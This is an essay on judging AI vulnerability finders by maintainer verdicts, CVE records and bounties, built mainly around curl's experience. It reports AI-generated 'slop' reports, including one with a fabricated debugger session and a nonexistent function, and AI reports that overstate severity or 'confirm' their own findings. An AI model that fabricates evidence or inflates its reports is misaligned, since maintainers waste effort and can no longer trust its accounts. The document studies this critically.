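# Maintainer acceptance, CVE records and bug bounties as measures of AI vulnerability finding

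## Vulnerability reports and the people who judge them

A software vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets someone get around its security, for example to read a secret password or change a file that only its owner should be able to change. People who find vulnerabilities usually report them to the program's maintainers, who look after the software and decide what to fix and what to publish. Human researchers used to find vulnerabilities with the help of some automatic testing tools, but AI systems now find a large share of them. In July 2026 the CVE Program, which runs the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, held a forum on this change. According to the published notes (CVE Program, 2026), some participants said that reports had grown tenfold or more.

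Developers of AI systems that find vulnerabilities often judge their systems by whether a maintainer accepts the finding, whether it gets a CVE identifier, and whether anyone pays a bounty for it. Outsiders were making these decisions long before anyone used them to grade AI systems, and the people making them have other priorities.

### From discovery to payment

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. These phases are easy to follow in curl, an open-source project that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet, because its maintainers publish their procedure and the reports they have dealt with.

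CERT/CC distinguishes the finder, who discovers a flaw, from the reporter, who tells the maintainers. AI has made this distinction more useful. When the security company XBOW entered its AI system in public bounty programmes, the system found the flaws and the company's security team reviewed them before submission, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (2025).

The reporter decides whether to submit a report and hopes it will be accepted. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead maintainer, wrote in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022) that reporters have already put in a good deal of work and may gain a reward and the prestige of having found a hole in a famous program. A company that sells an AI system has another reason to want acceptance, since every accepted report advertises the product.

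A useful report contains a reproducer, also called a proof of concept, which is a script or input that triggers the fault. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, maintainers want to see the fault for themselves before they give up free time to work on it. Reporters traditionally submit in private so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before a fix exists. curl takes private reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, but under curl's current disclosure policy only the more severe flaws go there, and reporters file the rest in the project's public issue tracker.

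The next step is triage, which means checking the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, and rating its severity. In September 2025 curl had seven maintainers doing this, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). One of them usually answered within the hour, and the assessment could then take up to several days. The team dismissed most reports, moved some to the public tracker as ordinary bugs, and accepted a small fraction. The acceptance rate was already low before the AI reports. By Stenberg's count in 2022, the project had accepted 17 of the 129 reports it received in two years, about 13%.

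The people who triage reports want to protect their users, who stay exposed if a real vulnerability is dismissed. But when triagers announce a vulnerability that cannot hurt anybody, administrators drop other work to install an upgrade they did not need. Stenberg counts this as a harm to users too, and starts out sceptical of reports.

When maintainers accept a report, they write a fix, often with the reporter's help. They want the fix to work without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. The curl maintainers prepare the fix for a serious flaw in a private copy of the code and merge it into the public code no more than 48 hours before the release. Fixes for less serious flaws go through the same public process as any other change.

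The flaw also needs an identifier, such as CVE-2025-9230, so that a researcher, a software maker and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. Each identifier belongs to a CVE record, an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers within a defined scope, can issue one. Many CNAs are software makers who number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also lists research groups, national response teams and bounty companies. CNA staff want each flaw to have one identifier and harmless behaviour to have none. curl is its own CNA, so the people who accept a report there also decide on the identifier, and they have to do the extra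 work that every record brings.

The maintainers prepare an advisory along with the CVE record. This is a public notice of what the flaw can lead to, which versions have it, which change fixed it and who found it. curl's team warns the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release, then publishes the advisory, the CVE record and the corrected version on the same day. The people who run the software are then responsible for installing the corrected version.

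The record then also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NVD analysts add details that help people decide what to patch first, including affected products and severity scores. The standard score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns the properties of a vulnerability (how an attacker reaches it, what access the attack requires, what damage it does) into a number from 0 to 10. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April its analysts would add details only to records that meet certain priority criteria, and would stop routinely scoring flaws that the CNA had already scored. curl's maintainers consider CVSS broken and rate flaws as low, medium, high or critical instead, so any CVSS number on a curl flaw comes from somebody outside the project.

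The last step may be a payment from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. The sponsor wants to hear about dangerous flaws before an attacker finds them, and it decides whether a report is within the programme's scope and how much to pay for it. In 2025, someone who reported a vulnerability in curl could claim a reward from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, once the report was public. The amount depended on the vulnerability's severity. curl has since stopped offering rewards, but its reports still go through all the other steps.

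Different people make these decisions at different times, so "the AI found a vulnerability" can refer to several different events. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the notice to the vendor, the public advisory, the reservation of a CVE number and the publication of the record as four separate events. A count of an AI system's successes means little unless readers know which of these events it counts.

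### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any fault in software, whether or not an attacker could use it. Most of the difficulty in triage comes from deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities.

A hypothetical program for shrinking photographs takes a file name and a width from the user, and it crashes if the width is zero. This is a bug that should be fixed, but it isn't a security vulnerability. Only the user can cause the crash, and they could have closed the program anyway, so nobody gains anything and the crash doesn't break any security promise.

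Now suppose that a photograph with a false size in its header makes the same program write data outside the memory set aside for it. This bug is a vulnerability, because an attacker can email a user a carefully prepared photograph that, when opened, runs the attacker's code on the user's computer.

The zero-width crash can also go from an ordinary bug to a vulnerability without any change to the code. If a company puts the program behind a website where any visitor can enter a width, one visitor can take the service down for all the others. Maintainers regularly argue about whether the vulnerability in a case like this is in the program or in the website, which should have checked the width first.

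The CVE Program likewise defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, but reporters and maintainers can still disagree about whether a particular fault qualifies. In March 2022 a reporter showed curl's maintainers that a malicious server could send the program into a loop that used up processor time and, by default, never ended. The fault was real and easy to trigger. Stenberg ruled that it was not a vulnerability, arguing that any server can stall a transfer forever and that the only applications in serious trouble were those that already allowed endless transfers. The reporter disagreed, and curl fixed the fault as an ordinary bug. Reports from AI systems are subject to the same judgement. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that an Anthropic scanning service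 sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities in November 2026, and that the maintainers judged 36 of them to be just bugs.

### Why evaluators look outside

An evaluation's ground truth is the set of answers it scores a system against. Evaluators know these answers in advance if they planted the flaws themselves or chose software with flaws that other people had already found and fixed. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes a test that uses flaws found and fixed by others. An AI agent receives source files and the type of flaw to look for, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The graders also run the input on a fully patched build. If that build crashes too, the agent may have triggered something other than the known flaw.

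This happened during the test, when the agents found two new vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The answer key didn't cover them, so they needed an outside judge. To show that one of them mattered, the researchers developed its crash into an attack that ran code of their choosing and submitted it to Chrome's reward programme, which accepted it and paid $20,000.

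Evaluators can run the reproducer to confirm that a fault occurs, which rules out reports about flaws that do not exist, but this doesn't establish whether the fault matters. Syed and Khan point out that a crash does not by itself establish that an attacker can run code. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), researchers reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours in 13 code repositories for software built around AI agents. One met their criteria for a vulnerability and another was still awaiting disclosure. In the remaining 20, guards kept the behaviour from meeting the criteria under the conditions tested. Scoring by reproduction alone would have counted all 22 as successes.

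Some flaws allow a better mechanical check. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's script. XBOW tests for this by opening the page in an automated browser and watching whether the script runs, which comes close to observing the security violation itself. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, prefers such checks to a language model's opinion. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him on the "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW still entered its system in live bounty programmes, where the companies that owned the targets would judge the results.

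Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE makes the fullest case for relying on outside verdicts in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026). AISLE knew of no reliable benchmark that was hard enough for its system, so it tested the system on heavily audited software such as OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet. OpenSSL's maintainers have little time and don't want to issue CVEs lightly. Fort argues that when such maintainers accept a flaw, patch it, assign a CVE and credit the finder, the result is "as close to ground truth as security research gets".

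Fort has a product to promote, but the argument is good within limits. Outside maintainers have no stake in the AI system's score and know the software better than the evaluators do. This supports confidence in their acceptances, but not in their rejections. Maintainers who are reluctant to accept reports will seldom accept a wrong one, but the same reluctance may lead them to reject findings they should have accepted. Fort says that OpenSSL's maintainers reject many reported issues or fix them quietly, without a CVE.

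### Real status and verdict

An invented example helps to keep these two kinds of mistake apart. Maintainers receive 200 reports, and 40 of them describe real vulnerabilities, whether or not the maintainers recognize them.

| | Really a vulnerability (40) | Not a vulnerability (160) |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintainers accept (38)** | True positive: 30 | False positive: 8 |
| **Maintainers reject (162)** | False negative: 10 | True negative: 152 |

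A false positive here is a report that the judge accepts although it describes no vulnerability, and a false negative is a real vulnerability that the judge rejects. Sensitivity is the share of real vulnerabilities that the judge accepts, here 30/40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-vulnerabilities that the judge rejects, here 152/160, or 95%.

The maintainers in the example accept 38 of 200 reports, or 19%, which is close to the true share of 20% even though they misjudge 18 reports. They reject 10 valid reports and accept 8 invalid ones, so the errors nearly cancel in the total.

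Security people also use "false positive" for the finder's mistake of reporting a vulnerability that isn't there. In that sense, the AI system in the example produced 160 false positives, regardless of how the maintainers judged them. The finder's false negatives are the vulnerabilities it never reported. These don't appear in the table because maintainers can only judge the reports they receive. Fort concedes that the true number of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL is unknown. Outside verdicts therefore give some evidence of how many of a system's reports were right, but very little of how much it missed.

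The all-knowing observer is also a simplification. Whether a bug breaks the software's security promises depends on what those promises are, and the maintainers largely decide that. For some borderline reports, there may be no correct answer beyond what reasonable maintainers would say.

Evaluators of AI systems rely mainly on three outside judgments, each of which exists for a purpose other than evaluating AI. Maintainers accept or reject reports in order to fix their software and warn its users. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers so that everyone can call the same flaw by the same name. Sponsors pay bounties to learn about their own vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

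## How maintainers separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs

When curl's maintainers reject an AI system's report today, they usually agree that it describes a real bug, but not that the bug is a security problem. Deciding this involves several smaller judgements, and a report can fail on any of them.

### The steps of the decision

*not a security issue* (2026), a blog post about running AI scanners on curl, describes a bug that passes the early checks and fails a later one. One scanner found that curl's code for sending web forms with many parts calls itself for each new part, with no limit on how deep the calls can go. The scanner wrote a 150,000-line configuration file and ran curl with it, which overflowed the stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls.

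To count as a vulnerability, a reported fault must exist and be reproducible by anyone. Triagers check this early because they can reject a report about an imaginary fault without further analysis. In a guide for reporters on the blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks for a reproducer that the security team can build and run. If the reporter doesn't supply one, the maintainers have to write it themselves, since they need it to test the fix. The fault must also occur in software that people are meant to rely on. curl's disclosure policy excludes unreleased code, the project's test programs, and experimental features that are off by default.

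The triagers also compare the behaviour with the documentation. Stenberg says that reporters at curl often discover a peculiar side effect, and a maintainer then points to the warning about it in the manual. But documentation can also turn a bug into a vulnerability. If a function raises an exception when its manual promises a null value on error, that is an ordinary bug. But if the manual promises that a function makes text safe to put in a web page and it doesn't, the bug is a vulnerability, because developers have been relying on that protection. As *not a security issue* points out, AI scanners constantly flag mismatches between documentation and code, and only those that break a security guarantee are vulnerabilities.

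The stack overflow fails at the next step, which depends on the project's threat model: its assumptions about who the attacker is, what the attacker already controls, and what the software should protect. To trigger the overflow, an attacker would have to get the user to run curl with a hostile configuration file or command line. Anyone who can do that could also get the user to run a command that erases the disk, so curl's maintainers exclude such cases. The scanner had read the exclusion in curl's policy file and filed the overflow as an ordinary bug before any human looked at it.

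Other projects set different boundaries. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, don't trust data that arrives over the network, but they trust the operating system and the code the application's developer wrote. Chrome's team doesn't count attacks by someone who can already run programs as the user. The same kind of fault can therefore be a vulnerability in one project and an ordinary bug in another, so an AI system can't tell which it is from the faulty code alone.

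Maintainers may treat a fault as an ordinary bug even if an attacker can trigger it, if they judge that it does no significant harm. For example, curl's threat model includes malicious servers, but its maintainers will probably call it an ordinary bug if such a server crashes curl by making it use a memory address that points to nothing. The server could have ruined the transfer anyway, as with an endless loop reported in 2022, and the maintainers expect applications to survive a crash. They reason similarly about small memory leaks, though a large leak, or one that exposes secrets, might qualify as a vulnerability. In effect, they ask whether the fault gives the attacker anything new. The operator of a service that goes down whenever a hostile server replies might say that it does.

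curl's maintainers rate the severity of a vulnerability on four levels. LOW means the flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, and MEDIUM means it is less hard. HIGH means a serious flaw that isn't hard to exploit, and CRITICAL means that a stranger on the network can easily take over a system with a common configuration. Judging severity can also decide whether the maintainers accept a flaw as a vulnerability. They call some issues "lower than LOW" because the conditions are so improbable that they don't treat the issue as a vulnerability.

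AI systems can correctly identify a flaw and still overrate its severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 findings by Anthropic's Mythos model that had received CVE identifiers. The model rated eight of them Critical, 15 High and four Medium. The affected maintainers and independent scorers rated one Critical, 16 High, eight Medium and two Low.

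### Labels and assessment in public

Outsiders used to see the curl maintainers' reasoning on a report only after the case was closed. Since 26 October 2026 the maintainers have asked reporters to file anything below HIGH severity as a public GitHub issue, where anyone can follow the assessment and join in. In recent years the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below HIGH, so the change covers nearly all reports. Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that the team was overloaded and hoped outsiders would share the work. Attackers have slightly longer to study minor flaws before they are fixed, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

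The maintainers track each case with a label. Any new issue that they suspect might involve security gets `vuln:ASSESS`. When they reach a decision, they replace that label with `vuln:NONE`, `vuln:LOW` or `vuln:MEDIUM`. An issue confirmed as LOW or MEDIUM gets a CVE identifier and an advisory, while they treat an issue marked NONE as an ordinary bug. Anyone who objects with a convincing argument can get the case reassessed.

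These labels are useful for evaluating AI systems because evaluators can read the argument behind each verdict. But NONE means only that the maintainers see no security risk worth a LOW, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a real bug from an incorrect report. An issue still marked ASSESS has no verdict.

The number of rejected reports doesn't show how many were accepted, because some may still be undecided. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, curl had decided by 9 November that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner were not vulnerabilities. By 18 November, the maintainers had reviewed the full batch of 45 and accepted five. At least ten of the 15 published reports that had not been rejected by 9 November were therefore either undecided at that point or lost their acceptance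 afterwards.

### Forty-five claims from OSS Scanner

OSS Scanner is a free service in which Anthropic's models periodically search for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that have signed up. The reports go to maintainers without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Anthropic also sends out reports that people have checked, but its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

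One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one MEDIUM and the rest LOW. Each finding came with a reproducer, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg filed them as separate public issues over several days, to soften the blow for the team. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the initial verdicts:

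| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share of 45 | Real problem? | Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% | No | No |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% | No | No |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

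The scanner's success rate depends on whether ordinary bugs count. Of its 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Four of those five, or 9% of all findings, also had the right severity. The maintainers lowered the other from MEDIUM to LOW.

The 91% mostly measures whether the scanner can find faults by reading code. It is a generous measure, because a fault counts even if nobody would ever run into it. Stenberg calls many of these findings theoretical, unlike the bugs that users report after curl has done something they didn't want. The 11% also depends on the documentation, the threat model and the harm the fault could cause. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities.

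The 11% rate depends partly on the maintainers' standards. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a LOW vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified earlier in the year. Nobody had filtered the reports before the maintainers received them. The batch also excludes a HIGH flaw that an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner had reported to curl in September.

The 11% also leaves out 23 findings in the same email that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers hadn't analysed these by 18 November. If some of them are vulnerabilities, the scanner also made the opposite mistake, and no figure computed from the 45 would show it.

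### Five "confirmed" findings from Mythos

Six months earlier, curl's maintainers had reviewed a much shorter list. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos, which it was then withholding from the public. Stenberg accepted but never received access, and someone who already had it scanned curl instead. The report arrived on 6 May 2026, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

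daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that the security team spent some hours on the five findings and judged one to be a LOW-severity vulnerability and one to be just a bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. By the two measures applied to the later batch, two of the five (40%) were real problems and one (20%) was a vulnerability. With so few findings, one changed verdict would move either figure by 20 percentage points, so the figures don't reliably show that Mythos was better than OSS Scanner at recognising vulnerabilities or worse at finding real faults.

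The word "confirmed" is more informative than the percentages. According to the report's note on methods, the AI had rechecked every candidate against the source code before recording it. That check doesn't cover whether the behaviour violates a documented guarantee, and for three of the five there was no such guarantee. Stenberg found it a little amusing that an AI would confirm its own findings. An evaluator who reads "confirmed" in an AI system's output needs to know who confirmed the finding and which triage steps they covered.

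The report also described bugs that weren't labeled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all, well explained and with barely any false positives. Mythos was much more reliable at identifying bugs than at identifying vulnerabilities.

### Why bounty programmes reject reports

curl is one project with unusually explicit rules. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, looked at a wider range of verdicts. They collected 9,942 reports that 316 bounty programmes had made public on HackerOne, including 180 from curl. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them and turned down 1,400.

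"Invalid" is a broad term in this study. It includes the reports that reviewers closed as Informative, a status for submissions that contain useful information but call for no security action. A real bug can end up there. The researchers sorted the reasons for rejection in one class of reports, those about software revealing information it shouldn't, which was the most common class in the data. Several of their 15 categories correspond to the steps that curl's maintainers go through:

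- **Existence:** the problem is a false positive, or reviewers can't reproduce it.
- **Intended behaviour:** the software, or a tool it depends on, is working as designed.
- **Scope:** the fault is in a third party's service or outside what the programme covers.
- **Harm:** the exposed version number, file path or test password is public or useless to an attacker.
- **Severity:** the finding is valid, but its impact is too low for the programme to act on.

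Duplicates and spam have their own categories. A duplicate may describe a real vulnerability that someone else reported first, so its rejection is not evidence that the finder was inaccurate.

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the reviewers' decisions. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of each report and asked whether it was valid. They also trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, on four fifths of the reports and tested all three on the remaining fifth. The last row of the table, added for comparison, shows the result of accepting every report.

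| Judge | Verdicts predicted correctly | Valid reports recognised | Invalid reports recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 88% | 96% | 43% |
| Accepting every report | 86% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 did worse overall than a judge that accepts every report. Accepting everything scores well because 86% of the published reports were valid, a far higher share than maintainers receive. In the two years of reports that Stenberg counted in 2022, curl accepted about 13%. If GPT-5's error rates carried over to 100 reports like those, it would accept 12 of the 13 valid ones and 63 of the 87 invalid ones, so only about one in six of the reports it accepted would be valid.

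Zheng and colleagues made GPT-5 considerably better at judging reports about revealed information by retrieving up to three similar past reports for each new one, with their verdicts and the reasons for any rejections. GPT-5 then correctly identified 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29%, and still identified about nine in ten of the valid ones. Some of this gain may come from near-copies. In the example that the researchers describe in detail, the system retrieved a report that the new one cited. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell from 78% to 70% when it was given only the list of products and websites that each programme covers.

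This fits what happened when the scanners read curl's policy, which gives a reason for each exclusion. According to *not a security issue*, those reasons let a reader apply the rules to cases the policy doesn't list. A bare statement that crashes are out of scope would have helped much less. The models appear to have trouble separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs partly because much of what they need to know is in the maintainers' heads or in old discussions, and they do better once someone writes it down for them.

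The study also gives reason to doubt the human verdicts. The researchers found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation score had the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower score did. The scores were equal in the rest. In one pair, two reporters described the same weakness, which lets an attacker hide a web page inside another to hijack clicks. A reporter with a score of 8,342 had the report accepted, while one with a score of 44 was told the issue was merely informative.

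The apparent favouritism may have another explanation, because the two reports went to different organisations, Palo Alto Software and Kubernetes, and the Kubernetes reviewers decided as they did because nobody could use the hijacked clicks to change anything sensitive. HackerOne also raises a reporter's score when a programme accepts a report and lowers it for spam, so good outcomes raise reputations, even if reputation also affects outcomes. The study suggests that reviewers are more lenient with people they trust, but doesn't establish how much more.

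### Human reporters and the value of a bug

In October 2026, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that AIs are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity. He added that human reporters have the same problem, which someone could cite in defense of the AI systems.

It is unclear whether people or AI tools more often mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the OSS Scanner batch. The 43% can't serve as a human baseline, because by October Stenberg could see some AI involvement in every report from the preceding few months. The acceptance rate from before the AI reports is closer to a human baseline, and at 13% it was only slightly higher than the scanner's 11%. However, the maintainers' standards have changed since then, and the old rate doesn't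 show how many of the rejected reports described real bugs.

Maintainers also find it difficult to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In the April issue of his weekly email *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) described confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next curl release, then retracting the decision and calling it just a bug. An evaluator who recorded the verdict before the retraction would have credited the AI system or person behind the report with one more success.

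Ordinary bugs are also worth fixing, and curl's policy is to fix all known bugs, whether or not they are vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimated in May 2026 that scans with AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. A score based on vulnerabilities alone would leave out most of those fixes. The maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the OSS Scanner batch within two weeks.

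Calling a bug a vulnerability still makes extra work for maintainers. They had to do a security assessment for each of the 45 claims, and for 36 of them they could have gone straight to fixing the bug if the scanner had labelled it correctly. Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But a scanner that is too reluctant to claim a vulnerability could leave a dangerous flaw among minor bugs that nobody treats as urgent. Reporters seem to prefer overstating a problem to understating it, which Stenberg says is basically unheard of among researchers.

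## How the volume of AI reports changes maintainers' verdicts

Evaluators who rely on maintainers' verdicts need maintainers to judge reports consistently from month to month. That is hard for a small team when the number of reports it receives quadruples, as happened at curl between 2024 and 2026. Stenberg published figures throughout that period, so curl is a good case for studying how the extra work affected verdicts.

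### curl's figures from 2024 to 2026

A project's confirmed-vulnerability rate is the share of incoming reports that it accepts as vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg estimated that curl's rate fell from about one in six before the AI reports arrived to about one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. The number of reports also more than doubled in 2025.

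Stenberg suspected that people were sending these reports for the money. curl's bounty paid $500 for a LOW flaw and up to $10,000 for a CRITICAL one, which he thought was why reporters called everything critical. At the end of January 2026, the project ended the bounty and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026) that GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

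Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) found that 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a rate equal to or slightly above that of 2024. Stenberg also counted about twice as many reports as in 2025, an average of one every 20 hours.

| Period | Reports a month | Confirmed-vulnerability rate | Confirmed a month | Turned down a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 9 | about 15% | 1 or 2 | about 8 |
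| 2025 | about 18 | 3–5% | about 1 | about 17 |
| April 2026 | about 36 | 15–16% | 5 or 6 | about 30 |

The monthly numbers are rough conversions. The one for 2024 is based on the 18 May issue of *Daniel's week*, where Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project had just received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months in 2024.

In April 2026 the confirmation rate was back to about its 2024 level, but the maintainers were confirming about four times as many vulnerabilities and rejecting about four times as many reports as in 2024. Stenberg also had to raise his forecast for the year. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by the 12 June issue of *Daniel's week* (2026) he expected more than 70. The team took no reports in July and had a quiet start to August. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) then announced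 22 fixes for the October release, and by November he counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

### A slop report from May 2025

A slop report, usually written by an AI system, looks professional but describes a flaw that doesn't exist. One of Stenberg's favourite examples reached curl through HackerOne in May 2025. The reporter claimed that making data streams depend on each other in a circle was a new way to attack curl's code for HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and the output of a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed.

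The function named in the report as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) debunk what appears to be the same report, adding that the crash never happened and the processor register contents were also made up. Stenberg had little experience with such reports at the time and says he wasted far too much time on this one.

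Maintainers are right to reject a report like this, so slop lowers the rate without any mistake on their part. It also takes up their time. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025) wrote in the 20 December issue of *Daniel's week* that it felt as if he had done nothing but handle security reports that week.

Careful work can also produce a confirmed-vulnerability rate of around 5%, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish it from the slop of 2025. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in June 2026, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. curl's team confirmed one (4.5%) as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs to fix, documentation to clarify, and what Stenberg called a few false positives.

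### Why the rate recovered

The bounty, the platform and the AI tools all changed within about two months, so it is hard to say which of them improved the reports. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The numbers mostly support him. Ending a bounty can discourage people who send junk, but it doesn't produce good reports. curl confirmed about one vulnerability a month in 2025. If the only change had been that slop disappeared, the share of reports it confirmed would have reached 15% only if intake had fallen to six or seven reports a month. Instead, after curl stopped paying for reports, intake rose to about 36 a month and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities went up about fivefold.

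The platform is a weak explanation because HackerOne carried both the slop of 2025 and the good reports of spring 2026. Informal evidence from other projects also suggests that the tools caused the change. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. These projects are unlikely to have all ended a bounty that winter, so ending a bounty probably doesn't explain the shared trend.

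Good AI findings had also reached curl before the bounty ended. By October 2025 the maintainers had worked through 809 potential issues from the AI tools of ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% were real problems, including ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week*, 17 October). In mid-December three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, all found by AI tools (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week*, 13 December). So capable tools already existed when the slop was at its worst. The change in the spring may have come as much from more reporters having access to such tools as from the tools improving.

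The effect of ending the bounty on the slop is harder to judge. February 2026 is the only month in which the bounty was gone and the flood of better reports had not yet started, and the evidence from it is thin. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. A week later the number of reports had fallen, but Stenberg (2026), in the 12 February issue of *Daniel's week*, couldn't say whether this would last, and some slop was already arriving through GitHub. By the end of the month the number of reports had dropped a lot, and Stenberg wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub also gave the team no way to label reports as slop or publish the invalid ones, so there are few records from that month.

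Slop stayed rare after curl returned to HackerOne, as one would expect if bounty money had attracted it. But money isn't the only attraction. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that their project had never offered a bounty, yet such security reports had still increased by 600%.

### Projects where the slop continued

The recovery was less clear for other maintainers than for curl. The CVE Program's July 2026 forum included a live survey, which the organisers asked people to answer from direct experience. More than 700 people had registered. Among the participants, 49% worked on receiving and validating reports and 44% on assigning or publishing CVEs.

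Most respondents who commented on quality said the share of useful reports had fallen, and they described duplicates, false positives, and bugs reported as vulnerabilities. A minority said reports had improved and came with better proofs of concept. The CVE Program's summary suggests that teams with strong filters may be getting better reports than teams that accept submissions from anyone. Several respondents said obvious slop was disappearing and that reports now often look professional even when they are wrong. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and respondents had chosen to attend a forum about the problem, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of trouble exist than of how common each kind is.

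Little CMS is an open-source library that keeps colours consistent between devices. Its *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the maintainer tested whether anyone was reviewing the code before sending AI reports of flaws in it. The maintainer added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow." to a harmless part of the code. The code below the comment looks vulnerable but can't fail, because another part of the program has already checked the size of the data.

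Within days the maintainer received reports of a "high importance vulnerability" at that spot. The reports contained no analysis or steps to reproduce the flaw, and most senders didn't reply when the maintainer wrote back.

The maintainer knew in advance that these reports were wrong, which is rare for reports from outside. But the maintainer doesn't say how many arrived, and AI systems that read the code correctly would have sent nothing, so the experiment can't show how often AI systems make this mistake. Stenberg praises AI tools for noticing when a comment and the code disagree, which older analysers couldn't do. The experiment shows how this strength can also lead to false reports, because a tool that relies on the comment instead of the code will report a flaw that isn't there.

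### Unread, waiting and duplicate reports

AI systems can produce findings much faster than people can check them. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. At curl, a single report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

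Maintainers can cope with the volume of AI reports by not reading them. In a mailing-list discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer wrote that many projects now throw AI-generated submissions away, and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling senders that a report is invalid (*Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). This is an impression, not based on a count. A project that discards AI reports unread also discards the correct ones. If it marks them as closed, they become wrong rejections. If it doesn't reply, there is no verdict, and an evaluator who counts silence as rejection will underrate the AI system.

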